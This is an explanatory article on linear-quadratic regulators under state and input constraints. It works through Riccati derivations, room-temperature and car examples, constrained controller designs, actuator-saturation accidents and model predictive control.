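# Linear-quadratic regulators under state constraints, and when learning-based control is practical

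## What is a linear-quadratic regulator, and what does a limit on the state add?

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a feedback rule that keeps a system close to a target while limiting control effort. The system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the controller's action, plus random noise. The rule minimizes a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort. If the system and cost fit these descriptions and no further restriction applies, the best controller multiplies the measured error by a fixed matrix that an engineer can compute in advance. The *LQR* chapter of the University of Washington's lecture notes describes such solutions as among the most effective and widely used methods in robotics and control design.

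In practice, two largely unrelated problems can arise. The system may have states it must not enter, such as a temperature that would spoil the goods in a store, which is a reason to look for a different controller. The engineer may also not know the system's equations well enough to compute the matrix, which is a reason to gather data. Neither problem alone is a reason to choose reinforcement learning, which improves a controller through trial and error.

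### State, input and disturbance

Room temperature makes a convenient example, and Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use it as a real problem with one number to control and one number to set. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, u the heating (or, if negative, the cooling) over the next hour, and w the effect of everything else: sunshine, an open door, a crowd. Then

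x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t).

The number a is the share of today's deviation that would survive an hour without heating or cooling. It equals 1 in a perfectly insulated room. The number b is the change in temperature that one unit of heating produces. Larger systems have the same form, with vectors in place of single numbers and matrices A and B in place of a and b:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

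Here x is the state, u the input and w the disturbance. The state must contain just enough information to predict the future once the future inputs are known. For a car, position alone is not enough, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds will be in different places a second later. The disturbance is the part of the future that neither x nor u determines. Course notes from Polytechnique Montréal (2009) make the usual assumption that disturbances at different steps are independent, with zero mean and finite variance. They also state that states and inputs may take any value, an assumption that many treatments leave implicit.

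### The cost and its weights

At each step the controller pays

x'Qx + u'Ru,

where the prime turns a column into a row, so that each term is a single number. For the room this is just qx² + ru². The matrix Q prices deviation and R prices effort. The two aims compete, as Stanford's *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009) points out, since a large input can drive the state to zero fast. Only the ratio of the weights matters: multiplying both by ten changes the bill but not the best controller. Because the cost is quadratic, a room two degrees off costs four times as much as a room one degree off.

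A weight cannot enforce a limit, though. However large q is, the cost of being three degrees too warm is finite, so a controller that minimises total cost will allow it if the alternative has a higher cost.

### One step of dynamic programming

Leave the disturbance out for a moment and let V(x) be the smallest total cost that any sequence of inputs can achieve from state x onwards. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, V is itself quadratic, so V(x) = x'Px for some matrix P that is still to be found. Dynamic programming, the method of solving a long problem one step at a time, rests on a simple identity. The least cost from here equals the cost of this step plus the least cost from wherever the step leads, with the input chosen to make the sum as small as possible:

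x'Px = min over u of [ x'Qx + u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) ].

As a function of u, the bracket is a bowl. Since u may be anything, and the next state Ax + Bu may land anywhere, the minimum lies where the slope is zero:

Ru + B'P(Ax + Bu) = 0.

Solving for u gives the regulator,

u = −Kx, with K = (R + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA.

The matrix K is the gain. Putting this u back into the identity, and requiring it to hold for every x, leaves an equation for P alone:

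P = Q + A'PA − A'PB(R + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA.

This is the Riccati equation. P appears on both sides, but we can solve for it by starting with P = Q and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side until the values settle. Each round extends the planning horizon by one step. According to Stanford's *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator* (2009), the process converges to the right answer if suitable inputs can steer the system from any state to zero.

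Bringing the disturbance back adds the average of w'Pw to the bracket. This term does not depend on u, so the minimising u and the gain are the same with noise as without. Because noise keeps arriving, the total cost over an endless future becomes infinite, so it makes sense to minimise the average cost per step instead.

The derivation of the linear-quadratic regulator finds the best input by setting the slope of the cost to zero, which works if the next state can take any value. When the state is limited, the input found this way may put the next state outside the limit.

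### Kalman's result and the conditions for stability

Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, trace the problem to Wiener and Hall in about 1943, whose approach worked with the frequencies in a signal and did not easily yield algorithms for systems with several inputs and outputs. Rudolf Kalman worked with the state instead. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), he proved that, for discrete-time systems with a single input and a cost that weights every component of the state, an optimal regulator exists if and only if the system is controllable. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring the state to zero in finite time. The optimal rule is then unique, linear and the same at every step. If future costs are not discounted, it is also stable, so deviations die out. Kalman listed a penalty on the input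 and the use of several inputs among the easy extensions. The Apollo lunar programme adopted the theory almost immediately.

Later work weakened the conditions. According to UC Berkeley's *Infinite Horizon LQR* (2016), the Riccati equation has a unique bounded solution with a stable closed loop (the system with its controller running) if the system is stabilisable and detectable. A system is stabilisable if the input can influence every part of the motion that would not die out on its own. In this setting, it is detectable if every such part affects the cost.

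Stanford's notes give an example for each condition. In x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 0·u(t), the state doubles at every step and the input has no effect, so the cost is infinite whatever the controller does. In x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with Q = 0 and R = 1, the input affects the state, but the cost doesn't penalize deviation, so the optimal policy is to apply no input and let the state grow without bound. The system is then unstable under an optimal policy because the regulator minimizes only what the cost includes.

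### The scalar case, worked through

Take a perfectly insulated room, a = 1, with heating measured so that b = 1. Let q = 1 and r = 10, so that effort is expensive. With single numbers the Riccati equation becomes an ordinary quadratic, as Czech Technical University course notes show:

P = 1 + P − P²/(10 + P), or P² − P − 10 = 0.

P is the positive root, (1 + √41)/2 = 3.70, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. The gain is K = P/(10 + P) = 0.270, so the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.730x(t) + w(t).

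So the regulator removes 27% of the deviation every hour. Without disturbances, a room that starts 3 degrees too warm is 2.19 degrees too warm an hour later, then 1.60, then 1.17, and the total cost is 3.70 × 3² = 33.3. A smaller weight r on effort makes the controller correct deviations faster. The gain rises to 0.618 with r = 1 and falls to 0.095 with r = 100. If disturbances have a standard deviation of one degree, the gain for r = 10 stays at 0.270, the average cost is 3.70 per hour, and the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1.46 degrees.

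### Four meanings of a limit

Now suppose the room must stay within 2 degrees of its target. A disturbance gives this requirement at least four possible meanings instead of one, and a controller that satisfies one of them may violate another. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the hard, chance and average limits, and Schiffer and Janson use a limit on the expected next state.

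| Limit | Requirement | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | x(t) stays in the permitted set at every step, for every disturbance in a stated bounded set | Never more than 2 degrees off, whatever the weather within a stated range |
| Chance | At each step, x(t) is in the permitted set with probability at least p | In any given hour, at least a 95% chance of being within 2 degrees |
| Expected next state | Ax(t) + Bu(t) stays within stated bounds at every step | The forecast for the next hour is always within 2 degrees, though the weather may push the room further |
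| Average over time | The expected sum of a constraint cost over the period stays below a budget | The average deviation over the period is at most 2 degrees |

Hard limits suit cases where a single violation would be catastrophic. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists collisions, the attitude of an aircraft or spacecraft, and voltage in a power grid as examples, and adds that such limits require accurate models and some tolerance for cautious behaviour. Hard limits also require a bound on the disturbance. The most common model of noise, the Gaussian or normal distribution, has no bound, because even very large deviations have some probability.

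In the room example, unbounded noise makes a hard limit impossible to guarantee. Suppose w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree. The best any controller can do each hour is aim the next state exactly at the target. The next deviation is then w, which exceeds 2 degrees in size 4.6% of the time. The chance of staying within the band for 100 hours is therefore below 1%, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer. Widening the band delays the first violation but doesn't rule it out. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) gives this reason for preferring chance constraints when the noise model is unbounded.

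A chance constraint usually applies to each step rather than to the whole run. If a system stays within its limit with probability 99% at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. Requiring 99.95% at each step is enough to raise that chance to at least 95%, even if the steps are not independent.

The limit on the expected next state ignores the noise w, so it can be weaker than the others. How much weaker depends on the noise. If w always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, keeping the forecast within 1.5 degrees is the same as keeping the actual temperature within 2, which is a hard limit. If w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree, keeping the forecast within about 0.2 degrees is the same as a 95% chance constraint on the 2-degree band. Schiffer and Janson limit the expected state because this form covers both bounded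 and unbounded noise. The drawback is that one must work out the effect of the noise to know how far the actual state can stray.

A limit on the average over time still allows large, brief deviations. Nine hours at 1 degree off and one hour at 10 degrees off make an average deviation of 1.9 degrees, which meets an average limit of 2. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly write safety requirements in this form, using constrained Markov decision processes. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that a bound on expected cumulative cost is an indirect and often ineffective way to keep a system out of unsafe states. An average limit suits energy use or wear, where the total matters, but is nearly useless for preventing collisions.

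Engineers also use soft constraints, which allow the state to exceed its limit but add a penalty to the cost function when it does. This makes sense where the system can recover from a brief violation.

### Learning a model, or learning a policy

Everything so far assumed that A and B are known. System identification estimates them from recorded states and inputs. For the room, one logs the temperature and the heating for some weeks and picks the a and b that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, [x(t+1) − ax(t) − bu(t)]². This least-squares problem has an explicit solution, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can also give bounds on the error of the estimates. The designer may then compute the regulator as if the estimates were exact, which is called certainty equivalence, or may design for every model within the error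 bounds. The records must contain enough information to determine both a and b. If the heating always followed u = −0.27x, they would show only that the deviation is multiplied by 0.73 each hour, which fits a = 1 and b = 1 no better than a = 0.865 and b = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning starts from the policy, the rule that maps states to inputs; u = −Kx is a very simple one. Its practitioners usually call inputs "actions" and work with rewards, which are essentially costs with the sign reversed. A model-free method tries policies, observes their costs and shifts towards those that worked, without fitting a and b. In the room with one-degree disturbances, long trials at K = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would show average hourly costs of 3.89, 3.73 and 4.06, enough for the learner to choose where to search next. Modern versions adjust the many parameters of a neural network instead of one gain. Model-based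 reinforcement learning also fits a model and trains the policy on it, so it typically needs fewer samples from the real system. Schoellig and colleagues describe model-free learning as data-hungry and without an intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety. Trials can also do damage. At K = 2.1, the room would swing from too warm to too cold and back, with each swing 10% larger than the last.

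## Why does the regulator fail when the state must stay within bounds?

A limit on the state can make the regulator unusable even when an engineer knows A and B exactly. More data would not help, because the problem comes from the step in the derivation that sets the slope of the cost to zero.

### The step that breaks

Rearranging the sum that dynamic programming minimises for the insulated room shows where the minimum lies:

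qx² + ru² + P(x + u)² = Px² + (r + P)(u + Kx)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the heater does. The second is the extra cost of applying any input other than −Kx. If −Kx is available, applying it makes the second term zero, and the cost-to-go, meaning the least cost from state x onwards, is Px², with the same number P for every state.

Now leave out the disturbance and require every next state to lie within 0.6 degrees of the target. With q = 1 and r = 10, the regulator sends x to 0.730x, which breaks the limit whenever the room is more than 0.822 degrees off. From there the best permitted input is the one that lands the room exactly on 0.6, since the surcharge grows with the distance from −Kx. The cost-to-go then needs two formulas:

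- 3.70x² if |x| ≤ 0.822
- 3.70x² + 13.70(0.730|x| − 0.6)² if |x| > 0.822

The control law also changes, from u = −0.27x near the target to u = 0.6 − x when the room is more than 0.822 degrees too warm. A single P cannot give the cost in both regions, nor can a single K give the input.

In this example the limit affects only the first step, and the regulator can take over after that. In larger systems it may affect several future steps, and different combinations of active limits produce different quadratic pieces of the cost. *On the structure of the set of active sets* (2018) identifies this piecewise quadratic cost as the obstacle to applying dynamic programming to the constrained problem. The best input becomes piecewise affine, so each region of states has its own gain and constant offset.

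Disturbances complicate the cost further, because each round averages the pieces over every value w might take. Averaging a piecewise quadratic over even uniform noise produces cubic pieces. Schiffer and Janson point out that no closed-form solution exists once the state is bounded, even with known dynamics. De Angelis and Ekström (2026), in *A class of stochastic control problems with state constraints*, solve a continuous-time version by expressing the optimal cost in probabilistic terms, but obtain fully explicit formulas only in some examples.

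### Where LQR remains optimal

The regulator remains optimal from any state where it would never violate a limit. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) defines the maximal LQR invariant set as all the states from which x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) satisfies the state and input limits forever. Within this set, LQR satisfies the limits and has the lowest cost of all controllers, including those that violate them, so no permitted controller can do better.

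The set of starting states from which the regulator stays within bounds can be smaller than the permitted region. Suppose a car must stop at a line, and the cost function penalizes its squared distance from the line and its squared acceleration. If the car starts at rest, the continuous-time regulator overshoots the line by 4.3% of the starting distance. With a wall half a metre beyond the line, the regulator is safe and optimal from rest at any distance up to about 11.6 metres. From 20 metres, which is also a permitted starting distance, the car would overshoot by 86 centimetres and hit the wall.

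If there are no disturbances and zero lies strictly inside the limits, a stable controller eventually brings the state into the LQR set, and the limits matter only until then. With persistent disturbances, the limits may continue to matter, because the disturbances can keep pushing the state back towards them.

### The room with a limit of one degree

Suppose the room's temperature deviation must satisfy |x| ≤ 1 and the disturbance w is uniform on [−0.4, 0.4]. With q = 1 and r = 10 as before, the LQR gain is 0.270. If the disturbance stays at its maximum, a room that starts on target is 0.40, 0.69, 0.91 and then 1.06 degrees too warm, exceeding the limit in the fourth hour. From any starting state, the deviation approaches 0.4/0.270 = 1.48 degrees under this disturbance, so the LQR set is empty. If the disturbance never exceeded 0.27 in magnitude, LQR would keep any room that starts within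 the limit there.

One remedy is a larger gain, K. For gains up to 1, the worst deviation is 0.4/K, so a linear controller is safe only if K is at least 0.4. Gains above 1 overshoot, and those above 1.6 are also unsafe. The designer must cut the weight on effort from r = 10 to r = 3.75 for the regulator to produce a gain of 0.4.

Schiffer and Janson study another remedy, the truncated linear controller. It applies −Kx if that keeps the expected next state within a bound, and otherwise applies the input that puts the expected next state exactly on the bound. The disturbance can add 0.4, so the bound on the expected state here is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The actual state therefore stays within its limit of 1, even when K is the LQR gain.

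| Controller | Gain near the target | Worst deviation | Average hourly cost at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.270 | 1.48 (unsafe) | 0.1974 |
| Safe linear | 0.400 | 1.00 | 0.2167 |
| Truncated, with the LQR gain | 0.270 | 1.00 | Below 0.201 |

The costs follow from the surcharge. Write u* for the LQR input, J for a controller's long-run average cost and J* for that of LQR. Averaging the identity above over a long run gives

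J − J* = (r + P) · E[(u − u*)²],

where E denotes the average. The safe linear controller differs from LQR by 0.13x at every state, and its average x² is 0.0833. The extra cost is 13.70 × 0.0169 × 0.0833 = 0.0193, an increase of almost 10%.

The truncated controller differs from LQR only when the room is more than 0.822 degrees off target, and then by at most 0.13. Even in the least favourable case, where the expected next state is 0.6 every hour, the mean squared correction would be 0.00125 and the total cost 0.2146, which is less than the safe linear controller's cost.

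The expected state is usually much closer to zero, which allows a tighter bound. For any expected state m, the mean squared correction in the following hour is at most 0.0035m², and the average of m² is at most 0.061. The extra cost is then below 0.003, less than a sixth of what the safe linear controller adds. Truncating a different gain from the LQR one might do slightly better.

### Why one gain is too rigid

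Changing the limits to −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 should make the task easier, since the room may now be up to 3 degrees too cold. A linear controller doesn't benefit, because it applies the same gain on both sides and still needs a gain of at least 0.4 to prevent a drift above 1 degree. The truncated controller differs from LQR only on the warm side, and LQR's worst drift on the cold side, −1.48, is now within the limits. In their earlier paper, Schiffer and Janson attribute the difficulty to a lack of degrees of freedom, since a linear controller in one dimension has a single parameter with which to keep both the cost low and the state safe.

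The linear controller looks worse under Gaussian noise. With the same noise variance as before, LQR lets the room leave |x| ≤ 1 in about one hour out of 325. No controller can enforce the hard limit, so suppose instead that the expected next state must stay within 0.6. The state can now be arbitrarily large, so (1 − K)x stays within 0.6 for every x only if K = 1. That controller cancels the whole deviation every hour, at an average cost of 0.587, three times that of LQR. A truncated controller can keep the gain of 0.270 for ordinary deviations. The actual temperature may still leave the one-degree band, but with at most about a 4% chance in any hour.

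Yu and Ho (2020) identify two more drawbacks of linearity in *Achieving Performance and Safety in Large Scale Systems with Saturation*. First, a linear response scales with the disturbance, so a linear controller that keeps the room within 1 degree for disturbances up to 0.4 must also keep it within 0.5 degrees for disturbances up to 0.2, even if the tighter bound isn't needed. Second, the best linear controller depends on the disturbances only through their variance and maximum, so it guards against the worst ones every hour even if they are very rare.

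Their alternative splits each disturbance at a threshold. One linear response, chosen for low cost, handles the part below the threshold, and another, chosen for safety, handles the excess. They show that this blend outperforms the best linear controller on the class of constrained problems they consider.

One advantage of linear controllers is that engineers have well-established ways to measure how much model error these controllers can tolerate, and aviation authorities may want those measurements. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines which linear gains are both safe and stable in continuous time. It uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast the state may approach a limit based on its distance from that limit.

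If a linear controller must satisfy this restriction at every state, each independent limit fixes one combination of the inputs. A system with as many independent limits as inputs has at most one such controller, and it may be unstable. If there are more inputs than independent limits, a modified Riccati equation gives the best of the remaining gains. In the aircraft example, limiting the roll rate to 0.4 radians per second in either direction fixes one combination of aileron and rudder and leaves one to optimise. However, the usual stability margins of LQR may no longer apply.

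### Why searching over gains is hard

Even with a linear controller, the best safe gains are hard to find because the set of safe gains is often not convex, meaning that the average of two safe gains can be unsafe. Computers can solve convex problems reliably because any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Without convexity, a search can stop at gains that small changes cannot improve but that are not the best.

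The average of two safe gain matrices can be unsafe. For example, suppose two rooms each have a heater and follow x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where x is the deviation from the target temperature and must stay within 1 degree. One gain matrix produces the next state (4x₂, 0), and another produces (0, 4x₁). Each brings both rooms to their targets in two steps, and if both rooms start 0.1 degrees off, neither is ever more than 0.4 degrees off. The average of the two matrices produces (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles the deviations at every step. They grow to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6 degrees, which exceeds the limit.

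*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to repeated multiplication. Without disturbances, the state after k steps is (A − BK)ᵏx(0), so a simple limit on the state becomes a polynomial constraint on the entries of K, of degree up to k.

Their solution is to choose the system's responses first and work out the controller afterwards. Let Φx(t) be the effect of a disturbance on the state t steps later, and Φu(t) its effect on the input. The state is then a sum of past disturbances, each multiplied by one of the Φx(t), so it depends linearly on the unknowns. The responses must also be physically possible, which requires

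Φx(1) = I and Φx(t+1) = AΦx(t) + BΦu(t),

where I is the identity matrix. These equations are linear too, and the whole problem becomes convex. Dean and colleagues minimise the average quadratic cost while enforcing the limits for the worst disturbance in a bounded set.

In the room, the responses are a list of numbers, and the worst deviation is 0.4 times the sum of their absolute values, so the sum must be at most 2.5. With a fixed gain, the list is 1, (1 − K), (1 − K)² and so on, which sums to 1/K and again gives K ≥ 0.4. If the controller can also use past disturbances, the best list is approximately 1, 0.66, 0.42, 0.24, 0.12, 0.05, 0.01 and then zeros, and the average cost falls from 0.2167 to 0.2107. No linear controller, with or without memory, can achieve a lower cost here, but the truncated controller does.

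For Gaussian noise and chance constraints, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) solves for the joint covariance of state and input instead of solving for the gain directly. Under a linear controller the state is Gaussian in the long run, so its covariance matrix determines the probability of crossing a limit. The cost, the dynamics and the chance constraints are all linear in the joint covariance, so a standard convex program can find the best covariance, and the gain can be computed from it.

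In the room with Gaussian noise, suppose the temperature must be within 1 degree of its target with 99.9% probability each hour. The average x² must then be at most 0.0924, which requires a gain of at least 0.35. At this minimum gain, the cost is 0.2055, 4% more than LQR's.

### Heavier weights

Engineers often respond to a violated limit by adjusting the weights and running the regulator again. This can work, as in the room example, where cutting r to 3.75 produced a safe controller. Raising q from 1 to 2.67 instead would have given the same gain.

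However, the controller now responds more strongly everywhere, including near the target, where the state was in no danger of leaving its bounds. In the room, the mean squared heating effort rises by 60%. The new weights also no longer reflect the owner's priorities, because they give effort less relative weight even though it costs the owner as much as before.

The right weights also depend on the disturbance. If w could reach 0.5, the gain would have to be at least 0.5, and r would have to fall to 2. If w could exceed 1, no weights would work, because a single disturbance could push the room from its target past the limit. The regulator's calculation does not include the limits, so the designer has to check them separately after every change.

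In systems with momentum, putting a heavier weight on the limited quantity may not change how far it exceeds its limit. The car overshoots its line by 4.3% of the starting distance for every positive weight on position and acceleration, so raising the weight on position only gets it to the line sooner. Penalising speed as well reduces the overshoot, and removes it when the weight on squared speed is at least 2√(qr), where q and r are the weights on squared position and squared acceleration.

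### Momentum and braking distance

Truncation worked in the room because one hour of heating or cooling could always bring the expected temperature back within bounds, but a single control step cannot always do the same for a car's expected state.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, travelling towards it at 12 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 6 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 144/12 = 12 metres. The car is still in a permitted position, but no controller can stop it before the wall. Even with full braking from this moment, it hits the wall at 4.9 metres per second.

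A controller that checks only the next position would do worse. If it acts every tenth of a second, the car moves 1.2 metres between checks, so when the car is 10 metres from the wall, the next position is still within bounds and the controller doesn't change the input. The predicted position crosses the wall only when the car is about 1.2 metres away. Stopping within that distance would take a deceleration of 60 metres per second squared, ten times what the brakes can provide.

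A useful limit for the car therefore involves both position and speed. The distance to the wall must be at least v²/12, where v is the speed, so at 10 metres the speed must not exceed 10.95 metres per second. Mestres and colleagues describe such cases by their relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the limited quantity before the input appears. A limit on position has relative degree two, because braking changes position only by changing speed. Schiffer and Janson leave systems that cannot return to safety in one step as an open problem for their method, and note that it isn't even clear how to define safety for such systems when the noise is unbounded.

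Correcting inputs can also cause instability. Mestres and colleagues cite several recent results in which a safety filter minimally changes a stable controller's inputs and the combined system becomes unstable. The limited quantity stays within bounds while other parts of the state grow. LQR's original stability guarantee covers only the uncorrected controller, so a designer who adds a correction needs to check stability again.

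### Limited inputs and the Gripen accidents

Stronger brakes would shorten the car's braking distance, but every real actuator has a maximum output. If a system is unstable without control, that maximum limits the states from which any controller can recover.

In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with |u| ≤ 1, the strongest correction at x = 5 gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the state stays where it is. Once |x| exceeds 5, the excess grows by at least 20% at each step whatever the controller does. If the permitted range were |x| ≤ 10, the state would eventually leave it from any starting point with |x| > 5, which is half the range. Disturbances of up to 0.4 shrink the range that a controller can guarantee to hold from |x| ≤ 5 to |x| ≤ 3.

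In *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, Braslavsky and Middleton write that reducing the gain so that the controller rarely reaches its maximum is useful for systems that are stable on their own, but makes unstable ones too sensitive. In the example, with q = 1 and r = 10, the LQR gain is 0.488. A gain of 0.25 would still stabilise the system, but the same disturbances would cause five times the variance in the state. The state would then move more often towards the region where full effort isn't enough. Braslavsky and Middleton propose switching between a linear controller for small deviations and one based on the fastest possible recovery for large ones.

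No controller with bounded inputs can stabilise an unstable linear system from every starting state, as Stein (1989) explained in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, later published as Stein (2003). A large enough deviation along an unstable direction grows faster than the input can reduce it. The same holds when the limit is on how fast the input can change.

Stein illustrated the point with a simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, a small pitch deviation would have doubled in about 0.12 seconds in some flight conditions. The simulated controller handled small commands well enough, though with about 100% overshoot. For larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and their movement took on a triangular pattern. A very small further increase in the command made the aircraft diverge. Tests with only small commands would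 have given little warning of the divergence.

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen was also unstable by design, with deviations growing about half as fast as on the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, in one of its first test flights. Before the official findings came out, media reports blamed how the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Stein confirmed in his 2003 article that investigators had attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators, meaning actuators working at their limit.

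Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed on 8 August 1993 at Långholmen in Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation authority, Statens haverikommission, examines the accident. Stein attributes the crash to similar causes. Another redesign succeeded, and the manufacturer had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

These accidents involved a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, so they aren't examples of LQR crossing a limit on the state. They show what happens when a design that works for small deviations reaches an actuator limit in an unstable system. Stein argued that engineers could reduce the danger by designing for slower actuators, but that the aircraft would then reject disturbances less well. Designers must also restrict the pilot's commands and check that the worst disturbances cannot push the aircraft beyond the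 region from which it can recover.

A limit on the state can serve this purpose, as Stein's simplified account of the 1986 Chernobyl accident shows. The reactor was stable at its normal power of 3,200 megawatts of heat but unstable at low power, so the operating rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. On the night of the accident, the operators ran it at 200 megawatts and switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. When the reaction began to accelerate, the control system inserted all three available banks of control rods at maximum speed, which Stein describes as "too little control authority, applied too slowly". He criticises the plant's designers for relying on a written rule to keep the reactor out of the unstable region when they could have built reliable hardware to enforce the limit.

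## What solves the bounded problem when the model is known?

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps a system within its limits by planning ahead. At each step, the controller measures the state, computes the lowest-cost sequence of inputs that respects the limits over the next N steps, and applies only the first input. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the controller finds this sequence by solving a quadratic program, a convex problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

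The derivation of LQR requires the slope of the cost to be zero, but the slope at the solution of a quadratic program can be nonzero, as long as no permitted change of the inputs lowers the cost.

### One plan per step

Write x₀ for the measured state, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the predicted ones. The controller chooses u₀ to u_{N−1} to minimise

x₀'Qx₀ + u₀'Ru₀ + … + x_{N−1}'Qx_{N−1} + u_{N−1}'Ru_{N−1} + x_N'Px_N

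subject to x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k and to the limits on every predicted state and input. The last term stands in for everything after the plan ends. With P from the Riccati equation, it equals the cost that LQR would incur from x_N onwards if no limit got in the way.

Take the insulated room again, with q = 1, r = 10, no disturbance and a limit of 0.6 degrees on every later temperature. The room starts 1 degree too warm and the controller plans two hours ahead. Since the inputs determine the predicted temperatures, the cost is

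1 + 10u₀² + (1 + u₀)² + 10u₁² + 3.70(1 + u₀ + u₁)²,

and both 1 + u₀ and 1 + u₀ + u₁ must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The solution is u₀ = −0.4 and u₁ = −0.162, with predicted temperatures of 0.6 and 0.438 and a total cost of 3.93. LQR would have cost 3.70, but it would have left the room at 0.73 after the first hour.

The controller applies −0.4 and waits. If nothing disturbs the room, the next plan begins with −0.162, as expected. If someone has opened a window, the next plan starts from the new measured temperature. Each plan ignores future measurements, but replanning after each new measurement provides feedback.

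### How far ahead to plan

If a plan ends too early, x_N'Px_N may be a wrong estimate of the remaining cost, because it is correct only if LQR can take over at x_N without breaking a limit. Sznaier and Damborg (1987), in *Suboptimal control of linear systems with state and control inequality constraints*, showed that online quadratic programming gives the optimal controller if computing time is unlimited. Their method uses the LQR invariant set, from which the regulator never breaks a limit. If the plan ends inside this set, appending u = −Kx gives the best infinite sequence of inputs. Otherwise, the controller increases N and solves again.

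The finite problem drops all limits after step N, so its optimal cost can never exceed that of the full problem. If its optimal plan ends in the LQR set, using the regulator from then on satisfies the dropped limits and achieves the finite problem's optimal cost. The plan followed by the regulator is therefore optimal for the full problem.

The unstable system from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with |u| ≤ 1, illustrates the test. Its LQR gain of 0.488 respects the input limit when |x| is at most 2.05. Starting from x = 4, a three-move plan applies the largest allowed input at every step and ends at 3.27, where the regulator would need an input of −1.60, which exceeds the limit. A six-move plan ends at 2.01, where the regulator needs −0.98, which is within the limit. The cost is 156.5, compared with 109.7 without the input limit.

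A finite N suffices whenever some permitted sequence has a finite total cost, provided that the cost weights every component of the state and zero lies strictly inside the limits. Each step outside the LQR set adds at least a fixed positive amount to the total, so the total would be infinite if the state stayed outside forever. In the example, each such step costs at least 2.05² ≈ 4.2, so a total of 156.5 allows at most 37 of them, and the actual number is six.

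However, no single N works for all states. From x = 4.9 the plan needs 19 moves, and from 4.99 it needs 32. At x = 5, the largest allowed input can only hold the state in place, so no plan reaches the LQR set.

Scokaert and Rawlings (1998), in *Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation*, turned this approach into an algorithm that finishes after a finite number of quadratic programs, and proved that the resulting controller is stable and optimal. In two examples comparing it with two other common forms of MPC, it performed significantly better on some plants and needed little enough computation for online use. One reason for the better performance is that its planned and actual paths match when there are no disturbances, whereas a controller with a short horizon keeps revising its plan even then. Nguyen and Gutman (2016), in *Fast Constrained LQR Based on MPC with Linear Decomposition*, later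 reduced the computation further by using fewer decision variables than conventional MPC, while still allowing the same starting states.

Planning around a constraint can add little to the quadratic cost. In the earlier car example, the regulator's path from 20 metres away hit the wall just beyond the line. The optimal permitted path has slightly different acceleration, stops for an instant at the wall and then returns to the line under the regulator's control law. Its quadratic cost is only 0.07% higher than that of the regulator's path, for any positive weights on position and acceleration. An MPC controller with short time steps comes close to this path.

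The designer could instead add just enough weight on speed for a linear controller to stop at the wall. This raises the control cost 0.27% above LQR's from every starting distance, including those where the wall doesn't matter. The retuned controller would still hit the wall from any distance beyond 20 metres.

### A control law computed in advance

In 2000, the main objection to MPC was that it had to solve a quadratic program at every step. Bemporad and colleagues moved this work to the design stage in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (2000). They showed that the first input of the optimal plan is a continuous, piecewise affine function of the measured state, so the controller can store the pieces and look up the one for the current state.

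The derivation starts by collecting the planned inputs in one vector z and writing the program as

minimise ½z'Hz + x'Fz subject to Gz ≤ w + Sx.

Only the measured state x changes from one step to the next. Now suppose we know which limits hold with equality at the solution. These are the active limits, and the subscript A marks their rows. The solution must then satisfy

Hz + F'x + G_A'λ = 0 and G_A z = w_A + S_A x.

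Each entry of λ, called a multiplier, measures how fast the cost would fall if the designer loosened the corresponding limit. If the active limits are independent, these linear equations have exactly one solution, and z and λ are affine in x. The first input is therefore a gain times the state, plus a constant.

A guess about which limits are active is correct wherever the remaining limits also hold and no multiplier is negative. Both conditions are linear inequalities in x, so each guess defines a region with flat sides. Where two regions meet, both formulas are optimal. A strictly convex program has only one solution, so the formulas agree there and the control law is continuous.

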